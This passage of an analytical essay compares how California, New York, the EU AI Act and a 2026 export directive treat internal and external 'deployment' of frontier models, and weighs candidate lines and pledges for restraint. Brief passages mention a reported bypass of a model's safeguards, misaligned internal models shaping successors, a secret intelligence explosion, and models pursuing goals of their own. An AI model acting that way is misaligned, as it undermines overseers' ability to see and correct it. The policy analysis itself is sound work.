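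The exception for evaluation covered "the frontier model or other frontier models", while the one for training and development covered only "the frontier model". An engineer could therefore use a model to test its successor without that counting as deployment, but using it to write the successor's training code apparently would count. The difference may have been a drafting accident, but read literally, it meant that a model was deployed once it started to help build the next one.

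Under that definition, a developer could not deploy a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A first violation could cost up to $10 million, and each later one up to $30 million.

None of this took effect. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley, the governor had negotiated an amendment with lawmakers and signed it on 27 March 2026. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repealed and replaced the original article. Its definition of "deploy" is the same as California's, including the exemption for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. It also dropped the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027, so as of early December 2026 New York's definition is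 final but not yet in force.

New York's amended law can apply during training, a stage that California's definition leaves out, because a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. Registration has opened, and the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law on 17 November, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported. But the statement has to contain little more than the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so the state won't learn from it which models the company has.

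*The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a federal bill from July 2026, defines "deploy" in nearly the same terms as California's law and adds that the model must be available "in interstate or foreign commerce". Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, which *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares with the other two states' laws.

### Markets and services in the EU AI Act

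The EU AI Act borrows its main terms from European rules for physical products. It defines "placing on the market" as the "first making available" of an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024). "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for first use, either to the organisation that will use it or "for own use in the Union". The Act calls the organisation that uses a system its "deployer", so a bank that buys an AI tool is the deployer and the company that built it is the provider.

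A model is the trained weights, and a system is the model together with the software that lets people use it. Own use of a system counts as putting it into service, but the definition of "putting into service" doesn't mention models.

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) excludes AI that its developer built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Under Recital 25, research aimed at a product falls outside the Act only until the model or system goes on the market or into service.

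Recital 97 contains another exclusion. A provider's obligations for a model should not apply when it uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds a condition from the same recital, that the model must not be one with systemic risk. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, falls into that category by default, so a frontier model is very unlikely to qualify for the exclusion.

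### Apollo Research's argument about internal use

Even if no exclusion applies, the EU AI Act must cover internal use of a frontier model in the first place. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that it often does, and describes four ways it could.

- The developer puts a system into service for its own use in the EU.
- The developer makes a system available for use in a business on the EU market, and that business may be its own.
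- The developer, or its staff, use the system from inside the EU, which makes them deployers.
- The system runs abroad, but people in the EU use its output.

The main objection is that the Act applies to providers that place general-purpose *models* on the market and does not mention putting models into service. A company that keeps a model in-house has not placed it on the market. It may have put a *system* into service, but most of the duties that matter for frontier AI, such as evaluating systemic risk, fall on providers of models.

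Apollo Research replies that engineers hardly ever use bare weights. The developer gives the model tools, permissions and an interface, and so builds it into a system. According to Recital 97, when a provider integrates its model into a system that it puts into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The steps are then:

own use of the system → the system is in service → the model inside it counts as being on the market.

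The recital's exclusion for internal processes gives this reading some support, since lawmakers would have had little reason to exempt certain internal uses if they thought internal use could never count. But a recital only guides the interpretation of a law and is not binding, and a court might hesitate to rely on one to find that a model nobody can buy has been placed on the market. Apollo Research itself calls the question open. Its argument seems the better one for a company with engineers in the EU, but it is weaker for a company whose engineers are all in California, because the Act would reach that company mainly through the output that colleagues or others in Europe use.

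The research exclusions probably would not apply to an ordinary frontier developer. Apollo Research's examples of purely scientific AI include a model that researchers build to study how models misbehave, and one that simulates a fruit fly's movements. A coding assistant that helps build the next commercial model serves a commercial purpose. Article 2(8) still exempts the work on the next model, because that model is not yet on the market or in service. The same work could therefore be exempt as development of the next model but covered as use of the coding assistant.

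### How the Code of Practice reaches earlier stages

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how providers can meet their obligations under the Act. The July 2025 version requires signatories to assess and reduce systemic risk "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before a model goes on the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, explains that evaluations become due when the computing power used to train a model, the computing power it uses to answer, or its access to tools and systems crosses set thresholds. Signatories must also report serious incidents, such as serious cybersecurity breaches, throughout the lifecycle.

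Under the Code, therefore, giving a model new tools can create a duty even if access to the model doesn't change, which is rare in these laws. But the Code applies only to models that already fall under the Act, so it can't settle the argument about internal use. Providers must submit the fullest documents, the Model Reports with evaluation results and descriptions of capabilities, when they place a model on the market. If Kwon and Casper are right, European regulators would mainly see the company's general safety framework for a model that never leaves the company. Signatories also define their own risk tiers and decide which risks are acceptable, so one could treat its own offices as a low-risk setting.

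### Four cases under each law

The table applies the definitions to four people who might use the same unreleased frontier model. It assumes a large developer and, for New York, a model with some connection to the state.

| Case | SB 53, and the amended RAISE Act from 2027 | RAISE Act as first signed, never in force | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's engineers use it to write code | Not deployed, but duties on internal use apply | Deployed, unless they are developing that same model (uncertain) | Probably covered if they work in the EU (uncertain) |
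| A paid red teamer attacks it | Not deployed | Not deployed | Probably not covered yet (uncertain) |
| A bank finds flaws in its own software | Deployed | Deployed | Covered if the bank uses it in the EU |
| A customer calls it through a public interface | Deployed | Deployed | Covered if the developer offers it in the EU |

The engineers are not a third party, so under the current American wording their use can't be deployment, however much it speeds up research. A freelancer is harder to classify. The exemption for development covers a freelancer who uses the model to improve that same model. But the exemption refers to "the frontier model", so it doesn't fit a freelancer who uses the model to write code for the next one, and giving that person access might count as deployment. A court could avoid this odd result by treating the freelancer as part of the company. In the EU, how the engineers'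 use is classified depends on whether Apollo Research's argument is correct.

The red teamer fits the American exemption almost exactly. In the EU, an attack on a model that is not yet on the market or in service looks like testing under Article 2(8). But giving an outside contractor access to the model might count as making it available, and the Act, unlike California's law, has no exemption written for evaluators. If the developer's European staff already use the model at work and Apollo Research is right, the Act applied before the red teamer started.

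The bank gets useful work out of the model, so its access is deployment under both American definitions, even if the developer provides the model on free credits. Free access makes no difference in Europe either, where the Act's definition of a provider, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, applies "whether for payment or free of charge". If the bank instead spends two weeks trying the model on old code before deciding whether to buy it, that is arguably evaluation, and the American exemption might apply. A developer could call a long preview a trial, but the word "primary" would make this difficult to argue once the bank had begun to fix its live software.

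Only the last case leaves little doubt, but the laws differ on whether a public launch after a preview counts as a new event. In the EU, a model is placed on the market only once, when it is first supplied there, so the public launch is not a new placement if a European bank already had the model in a preview. Under SB 53, the public launch is a new event only if the developer has substantially modified the model since the preview.

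### The gaps that Kwon and Casper identify

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper examined how these laws and one federal bill handle internal use. They found the same three weaknesses in all of them: unclear coverage, assessments tied to fixed moments, and regulators who don't know what models a company has.

The clearest example of unclear coverage is the word "extensively". Neither California nor New York defines it, so a company can't tell from the law whether the test is the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. Mythos Preview would have met the test easily, since opening a model to most of the staff is extensive use by any reasonable standard. A harder case is a team of thirty who run a model day and night on training experiments, because they may do more to advance the next model than the rest of the company combined.

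The missing definition has a limited effect because the term occurs only in the list of things that a company's framework must describe. The separate duties to manage the risks of internal use and send summaries don't depend on it. A company can also define the term in its own framework, which it must then follow, but then the developer sets the threshold, which is the same problem as with the voluntary policies.

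The second weakness concerns when a company must disclose changes to a model. Internal models have no customers who need a stable version, so a company can retrain them, connect them to new tools or make variants at any time. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that the company assesses in January and changes every day in February. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure. The European Code is better on paper, because new tools or more computing power can make an updated report necessary, but the provider still judges whether its earlier safety case has been "materially undermined".

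Quarterly summaries can also miss a whole stage. If summaries are due every 91 days and internal use begins on a random date, the chance that no summary falls due during a 42-day internal period like Mythos Preview's is

(91 − 42) ÷ 91 ≈ 54%.

In more than half of such cases, the public would therefore hear of the model before the state received its first regular summary covering it. A developer could send a summary earlier, but the law doesn't require this.

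Regulators also have few ways to find out what a company has not told them. Customers complain about a public model, researchers test it and journalists write about it, but an internal model produces none of these signals. California and New York ask for summaries of assessments but not the underlying test results, and neither can check the summaries independently. California protects certain employees who report dangers, but New York's law has no equivalent. Kwon and Casper compare this oversight with that of nuclear power, where inspectors work on site, and of medicines, where companies submit trial plans to the regulator before the trials begin.

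The federal bill in their comparison, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, shows how hard this is to fix. It would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and weights, even for a model the developer had not deployed, but officials would first have to know the model existed. The bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only when a model left "the custody of the developer", so a company could ignore the demand for years as long as it kept the model in-house and nobody reported it.

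A similar gap affects companies that sell nothing. In California and New York, the duties on internal use apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates. A well-funded company that trained a frontier model purely for its own research could have almost no revenue and no third-party users. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not have to produce a transparency report or summaries of internal use. Safe Superintelligence, for example, could end up in this position. From 2027, a California agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers, but this requirement does not extend to the definition of "deploy".

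Kwon and Casper attribute the gaps partly to the idea, inherited from product law, that companies first develop a product and then deploy it. When a model writes code for its successor, development and deployment happen at the same time. Covering all such use could burden harmless research, but exempting all research would exempt the use that advances the frontier most. Their criticism is persuasive about what regulators can't see, but less so as a reason to abandon the third-party test, which at least refers to an event that someone outside the company can witness and date.

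### The export-control directive of June 2026

The American government drew quite a different line, based on nationality, when it restricted access to Anthropic's models. On 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company received a letter that Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes as an export-control directive. It ordered the company to suspend access to both models by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the order came from the Commerce Department. An American official confirmed this to Bloomberg, whose *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

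Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers that evening, including Americans. The order did not directly require this, but the company said it was the only way to be sure of complying. A developer usually knows which account sent a request and often which company pays for it, but not the citizenship of the person typing. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality.

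Export law made such a line possible because it has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Applied to a hosted model, the rule affected people at every stage of the model's use. A Canadian engineer at Anthropic's headquarters lost access. The order allowed American customers in the United States to use the public model, and they lost it only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreign users. An American bank could have kept Mythos 5 for its American programmers but not for their foreign colleagues. Read literally, the order also shut out the British government's testers.

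The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials believed somebody had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. The company reviewed a demonstration and judged that the method was narrow and its results were minor, and that other public models could produce similar results without any bypass. It objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users on these grounds, and said that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government had published nothing that would let outsiders judge whether it was worse than the company said. Even a real flaw in the public model would not by itself explain why the company's own foreign engineers had to stop using it.

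Anthropic did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wanted a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Ten days earlier, Executive Order 14409 had ruled out mandatory licences for AI models. The directive did not require a licence before launch, but it could force a model to be withdrawn afterwards, which may be worse for customers who had begun to rely on it.

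The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. The controls had moved the frontier of capability in use backwards for nearly everyone outside the company, but the frontier of existing capability was unchanged because the models still existed. Of the measures described here that took effect, only this one took a frontier model away from some of its developer's own engineers, so only this one could directly reduce research capacity.

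The reduction was probably small, because the order named two models and staff could go on using all the others. Suppose a third of the researchers lost access for the full 18 days, and the two models would have made them 10% faster than the best alternative they still had. These figures are only for illustration. The company would then have lost

18 × ⅓ × 0.1 = 0.6

of a day's research.

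## Whether any single stage makes a principled line

California requires a transparency report when someone outside the developer first uses a model, New York's original text counted the developer's own use, and the promise Moskovitz remembered was about launches. A sceptic could call all these lines arbitrary, because access to a model widens too gradually for any one point to count as the beginning.

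### The argument from gradualness

The sceptic's argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Each stage differs only slightly from the one before it.
2. A slight difference can't decide whether a model advances the frontier.
3. So no stage can be the one where a model begins to advance it.

This has the form of a puzzle about heaps, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap. If one grain doesn't, two don't, and if two don't, three don't. Repeating this step enough times leads to the absurd conclusion that a million grains don't make a heap.

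The reasoning also works in reverse. If a million grains make a heap, and removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap, then a single grain is a heap. With AI models, someone who starts from a model that a few testers examine for a day will conclude that even a model on sale to everybody doesn't advance the frontier, while someone who starts from the model on sale will conclude that the testers' model advances it too. The argument supports drawing no line and drawing the earliest possible line equally well, so something must be wrong with it.

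The encyclopedia article gives three conditions for a genuine instance of the paradox. The cases must be ordered along one dimension, such as the number of grains, that decides whether the word applies. Neighbouring cases must differ so little that the word seems to apply to both or neither. And the word must clearly apply at one end of the series and clearly not at the other.

The eight stages of access don't meet these conditions. The number of users, their purpose and the safeguards all change from stage to stage, and not always together. Some of the steps are also large. During restricted testing, a small team finds out what a model can do, while during broad internal use, a company's engineers use it to write the code for the next model. It isn't absurd to say that the engineers speed up AI research and the testers don't.

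So not every stage differs only slightly from the last, but the sceptic can repair the argument by taking smaller steps. Suppose a company gives a model to one more engineer each day. If the frontier doesn't advance when forty engineers use the model, it is hard to believe that adding a forty-first advances it. This series meets the conditions, and a better list of stages won't get rid of it, because a company can always move between stages one person at a time.

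Most theorists of vagueness think such arguments contain a mistake, but they disagree about what it is. According to the epistemic theory, vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know, so some particular grain does turn the wheat into a heap. According to supervaluationism, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the vague word precise. On this view, it is true that some grain makes the difference, though this isn't true of any particular grain. On both theories, the claim that one more grain never matters is false. A rule about AI doesn't require choosing between them, because even if forty engineers is a borderline case, a model that nobody runs and a model that a thousand engineers use all day are clear cases.

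"Advancing the frontier" can be measured by how much sooner the next model arrives. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration of a one-month head start, that a thousand engineers with early access bring the next model forward by ten days. Each of them contributes a hundredth of a day on average, or about 14 minutes. That is too small to justify a rule, but it isn't zero, and the sceptic's argument works only if every one of the thousand contributions is treated as zero.

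### Lines that are conventional but justified

Lawmakers face the same problem and can work around it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* gives the example of a car tyre that loses its tread one molecule at a time. If losing one molecule can never make a tyre bald, no tyre is ever bald, and nobody can break a rule against driving on bald tyres. Lawmakers usually avoid the word "bald" and specify a depth of tread instead. For the same reason, they prefer a speed limit to a ban on "driving very fast".

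A line through the stages of access could be principled even if nothing singled out one exact point, as long as good reasons confined it to a narrow range. With a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, for example, a driver at 51 is hardly more dangerous than one at 50. The limit is still justified, because drivers can know in advance whether they are obeying it and the police can check. The exact number is partly a convention, since 48 or 52 would have done as well, but the reasons for having a limit rule out 5 and 200.

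Those reasons depend on what the line is for. Kolber (2021), in *Line Drawing in the Dark*, imagines a hundred women standing in order of height and someone who must decide where the tall ones begin. That person can't choose sensibly without knowing whether "tall" means tall enough to reach a shelf or to play professional basketball. Much of the disagreement about AI models likewise arises because people want the line for different purposes. Those who put it at public release often worry about criminals, while those who put it at internal use worry about the speed of research.

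Restraint was mainly meant to prevent the next, more capable model from arriving sooner and leaving less time to make it safe, so that is the feared effect considered here. A good line should then meet five criteria.

- It tracks the effect: models that cross the line tend to bring the next model sooner, and models that don't cross it tend not to.
- Outsiders can check whether a developer has crossed it.
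- It is hard to game by renaming an activity or slightly rearranging it.
- It survives changes of version, so that a new checkpoint or variant doesn't make the answer unclear.
- The developer can apply it in advance and doesn't find out only afterwards that it broke its promise.

### Six candidates

The table scores six possible lines from 0 (fails the criterion) to 2 (meets it well). The scores are judgements, and a few could reasonably be a point higher or lower.

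| Line | Tracks the effect | Outsiders can check | Hard to game | Survives new versions | Usable in advance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Broad internal use for AI R&D | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| First outside access | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| First outside use for work other than evaluation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Public announcement | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
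| General availability | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

The best case for drawing the line at the end of training comes from METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). A powerful model is a risk as soon as it exists, because thieves may steal it, employees may misuse it, and it may pursue goals of its own even during training. Researchers who handle dangerous pathogens must take precautions long before anyone uses the results, and METR thinks AI developers should too. Training is also the hardest step to reverse. A company can close a public interface or stop its staff using a model, but the weights remain for someone to steal. This is a strong argument for early security but a weaker one about the pace of AI, because most of these dangers don't bring the next model sooner.

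Training also has no clear end. Developers use checkpoints before the final one, and they may keep training a model after release. Outsiders can't see any of this. A developer knows it is training a model but has to forecast whether the result will be at the frontier, so the line gets only one point for being usable in advance.

Broad internal use for AI R&D tracks the effect best, and the company can apply the line easily because it controls its employees' accounts. But outsiders can't see when such use begins, and the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, points out that government action against known models doesn't affect undisclosed ones. Regular disclosures of the kind that Charnock and colleagues propose, or evaluators with employee-like access, could raise the line's score for visibility to outsiders from zero to one. The line is just as hard to apply to successive versions,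 because internal models change continually. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, a model can go from experiment to daily necessity without any moment that looks like deployment. But Anthropic gave an exact date for Mythos Preview, so a company can create a clear moment if it chooses to. The line scores one for resistance to gaming because a company can't gain much research speed without using the model heavily, though it can describe some of the use as testing.

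First outside access is a poor place to draw the line. The first outsiders are often red teamers, who do almost nothing to bring the next model closer. A developer that wanted to stay behind this line would have to delay independent testing or hire the outsiders as employees.

California places deployment at roughly the point when outsiders first use a model for work other than testing it. Partners then begin to benefit and rivals are likely to hear of the model, but the developer's own engineers may already have been using it for weeks. Partners know how they are using the model and could report it, though their contracts may forbid that, and a company can call a long preview a trial.

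A public announcement is easy to observe but also easy to postpone, as with the early GPT-4 in Bing. It can also come without a public release. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* notes that this happened with Mythos Preview. An announcement may prompt competitors to hurry, so a line drawn there may track one way a model advances the frontier.

General availability has the highest total, mainly because anyone can observe it. It contributes to the next model through revenue, copying, and customers who do AI research, but these effects come late. A developer can avoid crossing this line by keeping a model in preview indefinitely, but it would lose the mass market. Variants are a problem here too. For example, Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone but kept Mythos 5 for a few.

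Adding up the scores treats the criteria as equally important, and they may not be. If tracking the effect counts three times as much as each of the others, broad internal use and general availability both score nine. That weighting seems reasonable, since a line in the wrong place is pointless even if outsiders can easily check it. But a promise that nobody can check is also worth little, and broad internal use is harder for outsiders to check than general availability, though it tracks the effect better.

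The ranking also depends on which danger is being considered. If the concern is that criminals will get hold of a capability, internal use scores zero for tracking and its total falls to three, while outside work and general availability rise to seven and eight. In that case, people who draw the line at public release are largely right about misuse, though not about the pace of AI.

### Five imaginary models

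Suppose a company trains the most capable model ever built and never runs it. The company has still breached the end-of-training line. It has learned that its training methods work, and it has created weights that someone could steal. The training run has no other effects, and the company can't even be sure how good the model is without running it. Unless someone steals the weights, it seems wrong to say that the company has sped anything up by more than what it gained from learning that its methods work.

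Suppose ten researchers run the model to study its interpretability, meaning how its internal workings produce its answers. A line at any internal use would stop them because they are employees, and a line at the end of training would have stopped them sooner. Both lines would prevent work that most supporters of restraint want. But research by so few people isn't necessarily harmless. If one of them discovers why training runs keep failing and tells the training team, that could help the next model more than giving a hundred engineers a better coding assistant would. The case for allowing the research is clear only while its findings are used to understand or control this model.

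If all the company's engineers use the model to build its successor and it makes them faster, it advances the frontier in the sense that matters here. The four later lines exclude this case because no one outside the company has used the model, and that is the most serious objection to any of them.

A company might instead give fifty firms access to the model to look for bugs in their own software, while withholding it from the company's own research staff. The frontier has moved in the sense that the firms can now do something new. But this hardly speeds up development of the next model, unless one of the firms is an AI developer and uses the model on its training code. A pledge about the pace of AI should therefore permit this arrangement, though a pledge about dangerous cyber capabilities might not.

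The hardest case for a release-based line is a company that sells a weaker model while using a stronger one in-house. Each model it sells could stay behind a rival's while its research runs on something much better, so the company could keep a promise about its products without holding back its research at all. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected companies to release them. One predicted that companies would hold back their strongest base model, partly to prevent copying, and "distill it themselves to their cheaper models" for customers. The sample is small, and what the participants expected was not yet a practice.

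### What each trigger encourages

A rule that adds a fixed amount of work to every release also gives companies a reason to release less often. If a company finishes a better model every two months and switches from releasing each one to releasing every third, the public waits up to four months longer for a given level of capability, while the company's staff wait no longer than before.

In *Attaching requirements to model releases has…* (August 2025), Greenblatt makes a related case against requiring companies to publish safety information before each release. Greenblatt argues that companies are in such a hurry to release models that they do any work blocking a release quickly and badly. The requirement also implies that a model is safe until its release, although Greenblatt thinks most of the risk probably comes from internal use. The post instead recommends reports every quarter, or within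 about a month of a release, with extra disclosure when an internal model is far ahead of any public one. One suggested threshold for "far ahead" is a lead of more than a year at the 2025 rate of progress, or about 14 points on Epoch AI's index.

Greenblatt doesn't want requirements to start at internal use either, at least until AI greatly speeds up research. Starting there would make the rush worse, and companies would fight any duty to reveal models they haven't released. The alternative is a safety margin, which means a company's safeguards should already be good enough for any model it could plausibly train in the next six months. This works only while progress is slow and steady enough for an old model to be a guide to a new one. METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which makes the margin harder to maintain.

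One reader replied that safety assessments before release discourage companies from releasing models, and so could increase the chance of a secret intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle in which AI improves AI out of public view. Another proposed that auditors examine a company's testing and disclosure policies, and whether it follows them, instead of concentrating on each model. That would remove the need for a trigger, but the public would learn little about how capable the newest internal model is.

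*Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post from mid-2026, extends the worry about secrecy by arguing that the model a company uses to automate its research will shape the goals of its successors. If that model is misaligned, checking a much later model just before release may be too late. Delaying release without slowing internal use therefore does little about the main danger, and it leaves the public and outside researchers less time to understand what is coming. The post names the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and proposals for legal liability as measures that could widen the gap between internal and public models. It argues that partner previews probably don't help much, because they lack most of the benefits of a full release.

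The post concedes that release lets other developers use a model for their own research or copy it, and calls this "plausibly the biggest downside". It guesses that the benefits still outweigh the downsides. That guess is hard to test, and people who mainly want AI to slow down have good reason to give the downsides more weight. A footnote goes further and suggests that companies should release models that can nearly automate AI research *before* using them for that research, which would reverse the usual order of stages.

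Little evidence so far suggests that rules have lengthened internal use. Measured in days, internal periods have shortened since GPT-4, while the rules have multiplied. Competition probably explains this, since a company that waits loses customers. The incentive to delay release would matter more if using a model internally became worth more to its owner than the revenue from selling it.

If a rule were triggered by training, developers would gain nothing by hiding how they use a model, but an inspector would have to know what was running in a company's data centres and how capable the resulting model would be. The rule would also prevent safety researchers from studying the models they most need to understand. Developers would still make some of their progress in ways the rule doesn't cover, by giving old models better tools or letting them reason for longer.

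If a developer's duties begin only when a model becomes generally available, it can sell a preview to 200 organisations without taking on any of them, even if each organisation gives the model to 5,000 employees and a million people end up using it. A cap on the number of organisations would encourage the developer to choose large ones, and a cap on users would be hard to check inside other companies.

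### Duties that grow by stage

A developer's duties could instead increase in stages. The developer might have to secure the weights before training ends, test for dangerous capabilities before broad internal use (which METR considers the minimum), tell a regulator when engineers start using the model for AI R&D, and publish a full report when outsiders start working with the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes a similar approach in which oversight increases with a system's capability, from auditable logs of every change to visits by inspectors.

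Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, compares graduated rules to a dimmer switch, where a small turn of the knob changes the light only a little. With an all-or-nothing rule, a small mistake in placing the line can change the outcome completely. If a law should apply from 100 users and the legislature sets the threshold at 120, a company with 110 escapes every duty. With graduated duties, it would escape only a few. This answers the argument from gradualness rather well, because a forty-first engineer would make little difference to a company's duties.

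The strongest objection to graduated duties is that they never require a company to stop. It could secure, test, report and publish at every stage while its models doubled the pace of research. Such duties can make the advance safer and better known, but they can't establish what a promise not to advance the frontier means.

### A cap on the lead

A cap would allow a developer to use a model internally only if it was no more than a set distance ahead of the best public model. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a three-month cap would be 3.5 points. Fable 5.2's five-point lead would have exceeded the cap until the day of its release.

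The essay *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race?* in effect proposes a cap of zero, requiring a company to offer a model to researchers at rival companies once it uses the model internally. Companies automate AI research partly because a better research tool gives them an advantage in every other field. If rivals get the same tool, the advantage disappears, and each company has a reason to let somebody else pay to develop the tool. Companies value this advantage. According to the essay, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its models in August 2025 because OpenAI staff were using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, shortly before the launch of GPT-5.

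The author admits several problems with the rule. Companies might offer their rivals weakened models or charge absurd prices, and the government lacks the technical staff to check. Better coding models also earn a lot of money from ordinary customers, so companies would still want to build them. In the short term, the rule would probably speed up AI progress overall by making slower companies competitive again.

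The strongest objection to any cap on the lead is that a developer can always comply by releasing its model sooner. A cap limits secrecy and prevents one company from getting far ahead on its own, but it doesn't limit how fast all companies advance together. It would also pressure companies to release models before their safeguards were ready. Compliance with a 3.5-point cap would also be hard to measure, because the cap is smaller than the range of uncertainty around a single leading model's score.

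### An outside judgement of effects

A developer could also promise not to speed up AI progress by more than a stated amount, and let an outside reviewer decide whether it had kept the promise. The promise would be vague, but Waldron (2011) argues in *Vagueness and the Guidance of Action* that vague standards can still guide people. Waldron uses a 1917 Ohio case about a law that required drivers to keep to a reasonable speed, and argues that such a law guides drivers by making them work out what the circumstances call for instead of giving them a numerical limit. AI developers are well placed to make this kind of judgment because they know far more about their own research than any legislature does.

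METR's autumn study of Anthropic, an example of such a review, found an acceleration that the company had played down in its public report. But Lorica points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The estimates also varied widely with the method, and METR could call it only "plausible" that the July models had crossed the company's threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, so later reviews are likely to be just as uncertain.

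The strongest objection is that the verdict comes too late. The study took 11 weeks, and at the recent rate the best public score rises by about three points in that time. The study also measured progress that had already happened, but a developer deciding whether its engineers may start using a new model needs an answer before they have achieved anything with it.

### A sample pledge

These approaches can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The following pledge combines a line at internal use with a cap on the lead and an outside evaluator. The numbers are only for illustration.

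1. An independent evaluator will score each new model on a named public index before more than 20 of our staff use it, and again every month.
2. If the model scores more than 4 points above the best generally available model from any other developer, we will not use it for AI R&D, or knowingly let anyone else do so, until the gap is 4 points or less.
3. For this pledge, AI R&D means work intended to produce a more capable model than this one, including writing training code, making training data and choosing experiments. It does not include evaluating, securing or studying this model.
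4. While the restriction applies, evaluating, securing and studying the model may use at most 1% of the computing power on which we run models internally.
5. Every checkpoint and variant of the model counts as the same model, and the highest score among them applies to all.
6. The evaluator may publish, without our approval, the dates on which the restriction began and ended and whether we kept to it.

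The second clause compares the model with other developers' products rather than the company's own, because otherwise the company could lift the restriction by releasing the model. This comparison also deals with the heap problem. If each new model were only three points better than the company's last one, every step would look small, but the company's lead over its rivals would keep growing until it passed four points. The limit on computing power draws on *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, which suggests that limits on the total computing used to run a model are harder to game than descriptions of its purpose, though they track the risk less closely.

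| Case | Result under the pledge |
|---|---|
| Trained and never run | Allowed |
| Studied by ten interpretability researchers | Allowed within the 1% limit, but open if their findings improve the next model |
| Used by all engineers to build its successor | Forbidden while the lead is above 4 points |
| Lent to fifty firms to find bugs | Allowed, unless the developer knows that one of them uses it for AI R&D |
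| Stronger model in-house, weaker one on sale | AI R&D with the stronger one forbidden while its lead is above 4 points, whatever is on sale |

Some work would remain hard to classify. An engineer might use the model to repair a tool that both the sales and training teams rely on. A method that makes models more honest may also make them more useful, and its developers may intend both. The company could also distil the model into a smaller one that scored just under the limit, and use that for its research. The pledge allows this, which is a weakness if the smaller model is nearly as good at programming as the original.

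Claude Fable 5.2 was five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, so the pledge would have kept Anthropic's staff from using the model for AI R&D from the start until GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it, about a week after its release. But the scores are uncertain. If each has a 90% interval six points wide and the errors are independent, there is roughly a one-in-three chance that a measured lead of five points is really four or less. The pledge would still give a definite answer, because it relies on the evaluator's score even if that score is wrong.

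The disadvantage to the developer is a bigger problem than the borderline cases. The pledge takes no account of rivals' secret models, so a company that kept it might hold back its own research while a competitor used something stronger internally. Few companies would sign it alone. Even if one did, the frontier would still advance, because a developer could comply fully and still do its research with models almost four points ahead of anything its rivals sold, a lead of nearly three and a half months at the recent rate.
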